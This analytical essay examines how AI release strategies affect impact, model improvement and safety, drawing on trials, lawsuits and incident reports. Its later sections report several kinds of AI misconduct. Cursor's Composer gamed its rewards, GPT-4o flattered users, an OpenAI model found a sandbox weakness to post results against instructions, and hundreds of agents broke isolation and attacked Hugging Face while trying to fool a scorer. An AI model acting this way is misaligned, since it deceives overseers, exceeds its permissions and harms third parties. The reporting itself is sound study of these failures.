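A trial at the University of Maryland appears to show that access does harm. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which covered 2,379 students. Some of 30 instructors, chosen at random, received a study assistant for their courses, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and supplied with the course materials. In sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant, and participation in online coursework was 0.90 standard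 deviations lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

But Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access tried the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole loss came from that 15%, the assistant would have lowered each one's performance by around 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do that. Perhaps instructors taught differently once they had an assistant to point to, or perhaps weaker sections ended up in one group by chance, which can easily happen with 30 instructors.

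So the trial is poor evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, but much better evidence about take-up and how students use a general assistant when nobody shapes the task. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer. According to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university was considering whether to give the assistant to every instructor and decided to test it first.

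A trial in which instructors designed the AI tools found much larger gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers asked instructors to design whatever tools they thought would help their own students, gave them technical support, and randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which a term later. Instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated companies whose staff the students could interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer.

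Li and colleagues then compared each class's results on supervised exams, taken without AI, with its results in earlier years. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when they counted each student equally and by 0.26 when they counted each class equally. The margin of error is wide (0.06 to 0.59 for the first figure), and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Excluding classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams had changed substantially made the comparison cleaner but smaller. Student satisfaction and measured engagement did not change, so the usual measures of a product's popularity would not have shown the gain.

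The trials differ in subject, age group and model, so instructors may not explain the whole difference in results. Khanmigo also withheld answers and had little effect. Still, access alone achieved little in Tennessee and Maryland, and the larger gains came where instructors had built the AI into their own courses. The 19-university trial resembles a technical release more than a consumer product, because instructors built something specific with a general model and gave it to students. A developer can't do this for every classroom, but it can make its model easy for instructors to adapt.

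### Organisations and the slow arrival of gains

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a similar argument about society as a whole in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to improve quickly and be transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. A company could put the best model in every laboratory without shortening those trials.

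They criticise people who treat the obstacle as fixed, and then ask whether regulators and companies could speed up testing, for instance by simulating some of it on computers. On this view, the impact of a release depends partly on work that AI developers don't do.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the historical side of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with electricity as a leading example. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, many simply replaced the engine with one big motor. They saved some coal but kept the old building, with its machines crowded around the shafts.

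The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and shut down one machine without stopping the rest. Managers had to learn new ways to run and staff the factory floor. The economic historian Paul David, in a 1990 paper comparing the dynamo with the computer, dated the effect on American manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s. By then, four decades had passed since the first central power station opened, and factories had electrified just over half of their mechanical power.

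An employee who pastes an email into ChatGPT resembles the factory owner who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. She benefits, but her company still holds the same meetings and requires the same approvals. AI might spread through companies much faster than electricity did, because the software needs no new building and an agent like Astra, which can operate existing programs through the screen, removes some of the integration work. Still, the history of electricity shows why a technology can be widely used for a long time with little measurable effect.

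AI's effect on the American economy was still hard to see in 2026. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, that its effect on overall productivity appeared small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth had mostly begun before generative AI spread. They did most of this analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the much stronger agents that came out in the autumn.

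Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reached a similar view in November. Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of the data centre boom. The investment alone had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. The first figure is small because he assumes that imports make up three-quarters of the extra investment. Both effects come from spending money on AI and owning shares in it, and would exist even if the data centres stood idle, so they shouldn't count as evidence for any release strategy. Furman left productivity out of the calculation, and called the signs of gains there "debatable and not large".

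Americans work roughly 5.5 billion hours a week. If the 10 million professionals in the invented example were all American, the 30 million hours they saved would be about half a percent of that. Economists would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary variation in productivity, particularly if some workers didn't use the saved time to work. The lack of a clear signal by late 2026 therefore rules out a very large effect on paid work so far, but a smaller, useful effect is still possible.

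Official statistics also miss most of the value consumers get from AI. A parent who uses ChatGPT to help with homework adds nothing to GDP, and most ChatGPT messages are for private uses like this. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson ran choice experiments, in which people decide between keeping a service and taking money to go without it. They estimated that generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. People making this choice know they would still have a search engine, so the estimate already subtracts the value of alternatives, as the formula requires. The total is about a third of a percent of GDP, and people aren't very good at pricing things they get for free. Even so, it is the best evidence that wide consumer use already matters, and the models were far weaker then.

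### Impact without many users

The formula undercounts work that benefits people who never use AI. Carollo and colleagues mention research as one way that AI may already be raising productivity, and cite the Navier-Stokes result, AlphaFold and the use of coding agents in AI research. If a few researchers use a model to solve one problem, millions of other people can benefit. Similarly, when Mythos finds a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer.

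In drug discovery, AI used by only a few people could benefit patients, but testing the drugs takes years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used its own AI software to choose a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. In a trial of 71 patients reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Very few people used the software, but if larger trials confirm the result, patients who have never heard of it will benefit. The company began looking for the target around 2019, and the trials have taken up most of the time since.

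A mathematical proof faces fewer obstacles, because anyone who can follow the argument can use it the day it appears, but its practical value is harder to foresee. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture changed what mathematicians believe about points in a plane, and it may not change anything else for a long time. A scientific result may also need its own wide release, as AlphaFold's did.

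Results like these weaken the claim that a capability needs a mass audience to have impact, but they don't justify keeping models in-house. Insilico found its target because it was already working on lung disease and knew what a promising protein looks like. Selling access lets thousands of laboratories try the same with their own problems and data, and it costs far less per discovery than serving a billion people, few of whom are biologists.

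## Does wide use make the models better?

Serving a billion people could still be worth the cost if their use improves the model. The supposed loop runs like this:

1. People use the model, and their requests show the developer what they want from it.
2. The developer collects those requests, along with ratings, complaints and corrections.
3. It uses the material in post-training, to make good answers more likely.
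4. The better model attracts more people, who produce more material.

Greylock's *RL in Real Life* predicts that a product that keeps learning from its users "becomes the biggest self-reinforcing product moat". Greylock is a venture capital firm, so it gains if investors believe this about startups.

Learning from use depends on the developer being allowed to keep and use what people type. Most of this data comes from consumer apps. OpenAI's terms have let it train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. In 2025 Anthropic asked its consumer users, including programmers who use Claude Code on a personal plan, to choose whether to allow training on their data, with the setting on by default. Business contracts mostly forbid training, and since March 2023 OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in. Anthropic earns most of its money from business customers,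 so it can learn little from the use that brings in most of its revenue.

A developer that releases a model's weights receives no data from the downloaded copies, so it has to rely on outsiders to publish their fixes and fine-tuning recipes. Jamison and Yu tried to measure the benefit of this published work.

### Questions from users, judgements from contractors

OpenAI's early success with user data came through its API, before ChatGPT. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used requests people had typed into the Playground. OpenAI had told them it might train on their data, and it left out requests from customers' live products. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers, and OpenAI used these to train the model in much the same way it later trained ChatGPT. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3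 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Users supplied tens of thousands of questions, and the contractors supplied the judgements. A company needs some customers to do this, but far fewer than a billion.

### Training on users' reactions

Meta has tried training a chatbot on feedback from users of its Meta AI assistant, who can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues used a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to train a model that predicts whether a reply will get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, with a different weight on the predicted hearts for each, and randomly assigned users to a version.

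| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. The heart predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues describe the result as more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the last row. However, their helpfulness score comes from a model trained on the preferences of paid annotators, who may want different things than users do.

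Most feedback comes from what users write in the conversation rather than from a rating button. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Praise made up 1.25% of users' messages, but in 26.5% the user tried again with some hint of what had been missing. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a small Llama model rewrite the disappointing answers using those hints, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. An AI judge preferred the Llama model's answers to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of comparisons before the training and 52% after it.

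The gain depended on filtering out bad data. Without the filter, an improvement of 23.4 points shrank to 2.5. Knowledge of individual users also mattered less than the paper's title suggests. On one standard test, a version trained to suit particular users won 77.9% of comparisons, a version trained with a general-purpose score won 77.0%, and the model without this training won 20.9%. Both trained versions learned from real people's requests, but the general-purpose score did not depend on who had made them.

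Conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten people. That is a good argument for having many kinds of users, though 1,268 people is a small group compared with the users of a popular consumer product.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI scores a model's answers during post-training on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The model's character depends on how much weight each score gets. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

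User ratings can be useful in training because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also reward agreement because people like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the ratings and several other changes together weakened the main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

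The update did well on OpenAI's tests of maths, coding and chat, and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. People given this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

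Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt off, too eager to keep a conversation going and to praise the user, and discussed the problem in a Slack channel. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers despite a few experts' unease.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

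Altman said the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going further back would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. By November the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the cases. A newspaper's count also can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

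In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because HH also did well on whether users came back every day, which is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem with no easy fix.

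The loop also depends on better models attracting more people. GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users had wanted GPT-4o back. In October Nick Turley told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

Wide use did help OpenAI in one way, through feedback from the public. In a weekend, users found a fault that the company's tests had missed, and their complaints also showed OpenAI how many people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A developer can learn such things without training on anyone's data. Altman told Stratechery that October that he cared more about data than about loud users, but that when the two conflict, "the anecdotes are very often right".

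### Lessons from people at work

Professional users give more informative feedback. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent Cloud tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The programmer may accept a suggestion, edit it or write something else. Once the programmer has moved on, the system records the code left in that spot, uses another model to trim it to a sensible length, and trains the tool to suggest that code. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and was still improving as the researchers added data.

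When users correct a model's code, they supply a better answer, or at least one they were willing to keep for their work, whereas a thumbs-down only marks an answer as bad. Accepted code can still have bugs.

Cursor applies a similar idea to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions and can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are useful, but a new model generation usually brings much larger ones.

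Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail the task. Later it avoided risky edits by asking questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks faster than a simulated test would. That is plausible for code, because users notice when it fails, but GPT-4o's testers were also real users, and they rewarded its flattery.

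Whether wide use improves a model probably depends on whether users can see the result of its work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained very small models every night on tasks they seemed to have done well, judging partly from simulated users' reactions. In a customer-service test, the customer couldn't see whether the agent had completed the request. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the tasks it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping test, models trained on a higher share of failures ended up worse (a correlation of −0.81). Results from tiny models and simulated customers may not carry over to ChatGPT, but real customers also sometimes thank agents who haven't helped them.

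A coding session probably teaches a model more than a chat does, because a programmer can run the code, while someone asking for medical advice may never learn that the advice was wrong. As Brockman told Stratechery, chat doesn't necessarily reward a more intelligent model, which limits what can be learned from it. Chat still covers far more subjects and is the better source for learning about tone.

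SpaceX valued coding data highly enough to make it part of a $60 billion deal for Cursor. Its Grok models had lagged on coding, and Semafor thought Cursor's data would help them compete. SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, gave Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 extra training on anonymised Cursor sessions.

Work data is also sensitive. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding assistant, was uploading customers' entire code repositories, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company said it would delete them. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a separate worry that arose during the acquisition. Employers with such concerns buy AI tools under contracts that forbid training on their data, so developers often can't use the sessions that would teach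 them most.

### Improvement without a public

Cursor trains its models mainly on simulated coding tasks, even though it has many live user sessions. A program can check whether code works by running tests, and can do this thousands of times without human supervision. The same approach suits mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the known one or check a formal proof.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, from January 2025, by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without human examples of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Dong and colleagues, who want models to learn from users, agree that training on checkable tasks has greatly improved reasoning. But they consider it weak for open-ended work, where a score alone doesn't explain how to do better.

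Developers can pay experts to judge answers that ordinary users may misjudge. A doctor, for example, can spot a dangerous answer that a patient would rate highly. But experts are expensive, and Han and colleagues object that experts' preferences may differ from those of ordinary users.

Synthetic data, which models write, is cheaper. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution looked wrong, without correcting it. Training on 10,000 flawed solutions of this kind raised a small model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The flaws came from a dataset that people had labelled, so the method still relied on human judgement.

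The companies' records also suggest that a large audience is not the main source of a model's intelligence. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude since 2022, but Anthropic's models led on most of the tests in its November 2026 comparison, and OpenAI had to catch up in coding. Wide use has probably improved the manner and usefulness of assistants more than their ability to reason.

### Copying a model through its answers

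Competitors can also use a model to improve their own through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A competitor sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing access to the stronger model's weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers did this with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, which cost them less than $500. Their model, Alpaca, began to follow instructions much as OpenAI's did.

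Copying a stronger model takes more data but still costs much less than building one. At Opus 5.5's list prices, a million questions and answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $24,000. The copy improves only at the kinds of tasks the questions cover, and the competitor still needs a decent model to start from.

Any model that answers outsiders is exposed to distillation, whether they use it through an app or an API. An API is easier to query automatically, while a limited release leaves the developer fewer customers to monitor. Developers of open models often allow distillation, and many use it themselves, as Meta did when it made Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark. The dispute is about distilling another developer's model against its terms.

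On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

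The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Their developers could be waiting for each release and then copying it, but competitors would also need a few months to absorb published research. Distillation can't explain everything about these models, because a model's answers don't reveal how to build something like V4.1-Flash, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Distillation probably does more to explain how well Chinese models reason and act as agents than why they are cheap to run.

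Developers can make copying harder, but their defences also affect honest users. Anthropic's filters sometimes block harmless requests, and OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning, made partly for competitive reasons, gave DeepSeek an opportunity.

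## Which release choices are safer?

Both sides of the safety debate can cite the GPT-4o episode. The public noticed the model's flattery quickly, but only because OpenAI had exposed everyone who used ChatGPT's default model to it.

OpenAI's general policy is iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually stronger models so that the developer and society learn from each. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains how OpenAI came to this policy. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, to arrive in one sudden jump. A developer that expects a jump can only practice for it, and treats each system with more caution than its abilities seem to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks the way to make the next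 one safe is to learn from the present one.

The argument rests on three claims:

1. No laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a model, so real use reveals misuse and faults that tests miss.
2. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, those faults come to light while they can do limited damage.
3. People, companies and governments get time to adapt to one level of ability before the next arrives.

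Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also argue that wide access is safer because it spreads power. In an essay quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compare AI with cars. Societies made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws instead of stopping people from driving.

OpenAI allows for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, it might give access only to trusted users, or release tools the model had made without releasing the model itself. It also acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

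### Objections to releasing in steps

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the document's burden of proof, which he thought favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. At least one developer has made a similar shift in its written rules. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in companies' safety frameworks, reports that the developer used to promise not to release a model with a "high" risk rating, but now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the company judging whether they work also wants to sell the model.

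Critics also say that each release speeds up competitors. Google, which had been holding LaMDA back, announced a public chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. This objection fails if Google was about to launch anyway, which outsiders can't easily check. But OpenAI's API had offered the same basic models without provoking such a response, so a popular consumer product probably speeds up competitors more than a technical release of similar ability.

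The most serious objection is that weak models may teach little about dangers that appear only in strong ones. A serious fault in a new model that its predecessors hadn't shown in a milder form would be evidence against iterative deployment, and OpenAI has described something close to that. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses OpenAI's internal model for working on one problem for very long periods, which disproved the unit distance conjecture. Earlier models stopped and told the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

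In one test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on a public code site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, after spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen the new method and used it. One of them was an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so OpenAI's unreleased model helped a competitor's model.

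OpenAI's experience with released models had not led it to test for this behaviour. It found the problem because some of its staff were using the model under monitoring. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the work as a whole, since each step can look harmless alone, and then restored access. OpenAI counts this as a success for iterative deployment. The case is good evidence for starting with a small group, but it gives little support for a public launch because the users were OpenAI's own employees.

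### Who gets hurt, and what a developer can take back

| Channel | Who is most exposed | What the developer can undo | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer, and anyone its agents can reach | It can stop the agents and pause access | What the agents have already done outside |
| Limited access | People whom a rogue or careless partner could harm | It can end a partner's access if it hosts the model | Leaks |
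| Consumer app | Users, including children, and people they harm | It can change or withdraw the model within about a day | Harm to someone in a crisis |
| API | Customers of products built on the model, and targets of fraud or hacking | It can close accounts | Thefts and break-ins that have already happened |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone whom the holder of a copy targets | Almost nothing | Every copy |

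A consumer app is much easier to correct than a set of weights, but it also reaches the most vulnerable people.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
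|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this, since many people in distress would write to whatever was available. They are also sensitive to small detection errors. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, false positives would make up about 70% of the first row.

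Estimates from outside the company depend heavily on definitions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% touched on mental health in any way.

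Surveys give even higher figures because they count people who have ever done something. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, nearly 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63% had told nobody about it. The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a chatbot that flatters people may also seem helpful.

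### Whether the assistant causes the harm

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also saw more people face to face and did not report working any less. General well-being did not change.

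The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment, though 29% of participants did not answer the final survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who agree to give up AI for $40 a week may not be typical users. The result is still interesting because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and few were looking for company. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the AI. A work assistant, or a third-party app built on an API, could plausibly have the same effect.

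For people who use chatbots for company, the evidence of cause and effect is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up a close relationship with a chatbot tended to report lower well-being, largely because they spent less time with other people. The links were small, and unhappy people may turn to chatbots more. An earlier study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, also found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. It was OpenAI's first study of its users' emotional attachment, although ChatGPT had by then been public for about two years.

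Developers can influence attachment through design. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which some people were randomly assigned an AI that sought a relationship with them. They became more attached, and over a month their sadness when conversations ended grew faster than other participants' did.

Severe harm is rarer and harder to study. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations in Anthropic's Claude app. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by agreeing that somebody was persecuting them. Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk more thumbs-ups than average, much as GPT-4o's users had rewarded flattery. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the finding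 more credible because it is unfavorable to the company.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 accounts from users and people close to them, 102 of which involve delusions. The most common delusion was that the AI was conscious. About a third of the 185 people had a history of mental illness, but only 6% had a history of psychosis. People with bad experiences chose to respond, so the collection can't show how common such cases are.

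Withdrawing a consumer product can hurt people too. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, its users' posts expressed more sadness and loss than ChatGPT users' posts did after the change to GPT-5, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Of everything they were asked about, including other technologies, Replika users expected to mourn only a pet more than their companion. Ending a relationship that users have built over months is harder for a developer than reversing a faulty update, which can take a day.

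### Courts and regulators

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI and Altman, saying ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware cited his death in a letter to the company. They also cited a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his delusions about her. That September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children.

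In 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it sued Character.AI's developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June, and by mid-November at least eight had done so, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

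Some of the people harmed never used the product. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. In January 2026, California ordered xAI to stop the creation of nonconsensual sexual images of real people, after opening an investigation into images made with Grok.

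The lawsuits are relevant to the claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Society did adapt, but the first state sued more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, when hundreds of millions of people already used it habitually. The claim would look stronger if protections had arrived before the harm, or if harm had fallen steadily as people gained experience. OpenAI did report in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but the company set the standard and measured the results itself.

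### Did it take a mass audience to find these faults?

OpenAI also discovered after launch that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI says it learned this "over time", but testers could have held long conversations before the launch. The company has since built tests that use long conversations.

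Rare harms are a better argument for scale. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 981 people would on average contain fewer than one such person. A developer would need about 4,300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But a trial with 100,000 people, or roughly one in 8,000 ChatGPT users, would contain about 70. A developer could learn a lot about these harms from a closely watched release of that size.

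However, a trial finds only what the developer looks for. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed its small trial because OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery, but some of its staff had noticed the problem, so the company could have caught it without a full launch. None of the faults described here clearly needed hundreds of millions of users to find. If a fault escaped a careful trial with 100,000 people, in which someone read their complaints, that would be good evidence that some faults do need a larger release to find.

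### Misuse through an API

A developer that sells API access often deals with a company that serves the end users, rather than with the users themselves. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a startup that had used its models to build a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI's rules forbade political campaigning. Closing one account was enough in that case, but it works less well when the customer is also a victim. In December 2024 Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, sued a group that had used customers' stolen credentials to generate harmful images and had sold the access to others.

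Developers' reports show both the value and the limits of monitoring. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days tracing it, closed the accounts and warned the organisations. The monitoring did not prevent the first break-ins, but if the group had used downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to trace.

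OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up familiar methods. Reports like these include only the misuse that a company caught and chose to publish, so they can't show how much it missed. Closing accounts would also help less if banned users quickly returned under new names or switched to a downloadable model that was nearly as good.

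A general release through an API gives attackers and defenders the same model at the same time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats this as a game between attackers and defenders, and compares it with giving defenders the model first. In this game, when both sides get an equally better model, attacks intensify and defenders end up no better off. The result relies on estimated inputs and covers only hacking, not the other benefits of release. But it weakens the comparison with seat belts, because attackers, unlike car accidents, adapt to defenses.

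### Danger before release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. This keeps customers safe, since they can't use the systems, but other people may still be at risk.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a model it had not released. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had received faulty tasks that were impossible to complete, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.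 The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway.

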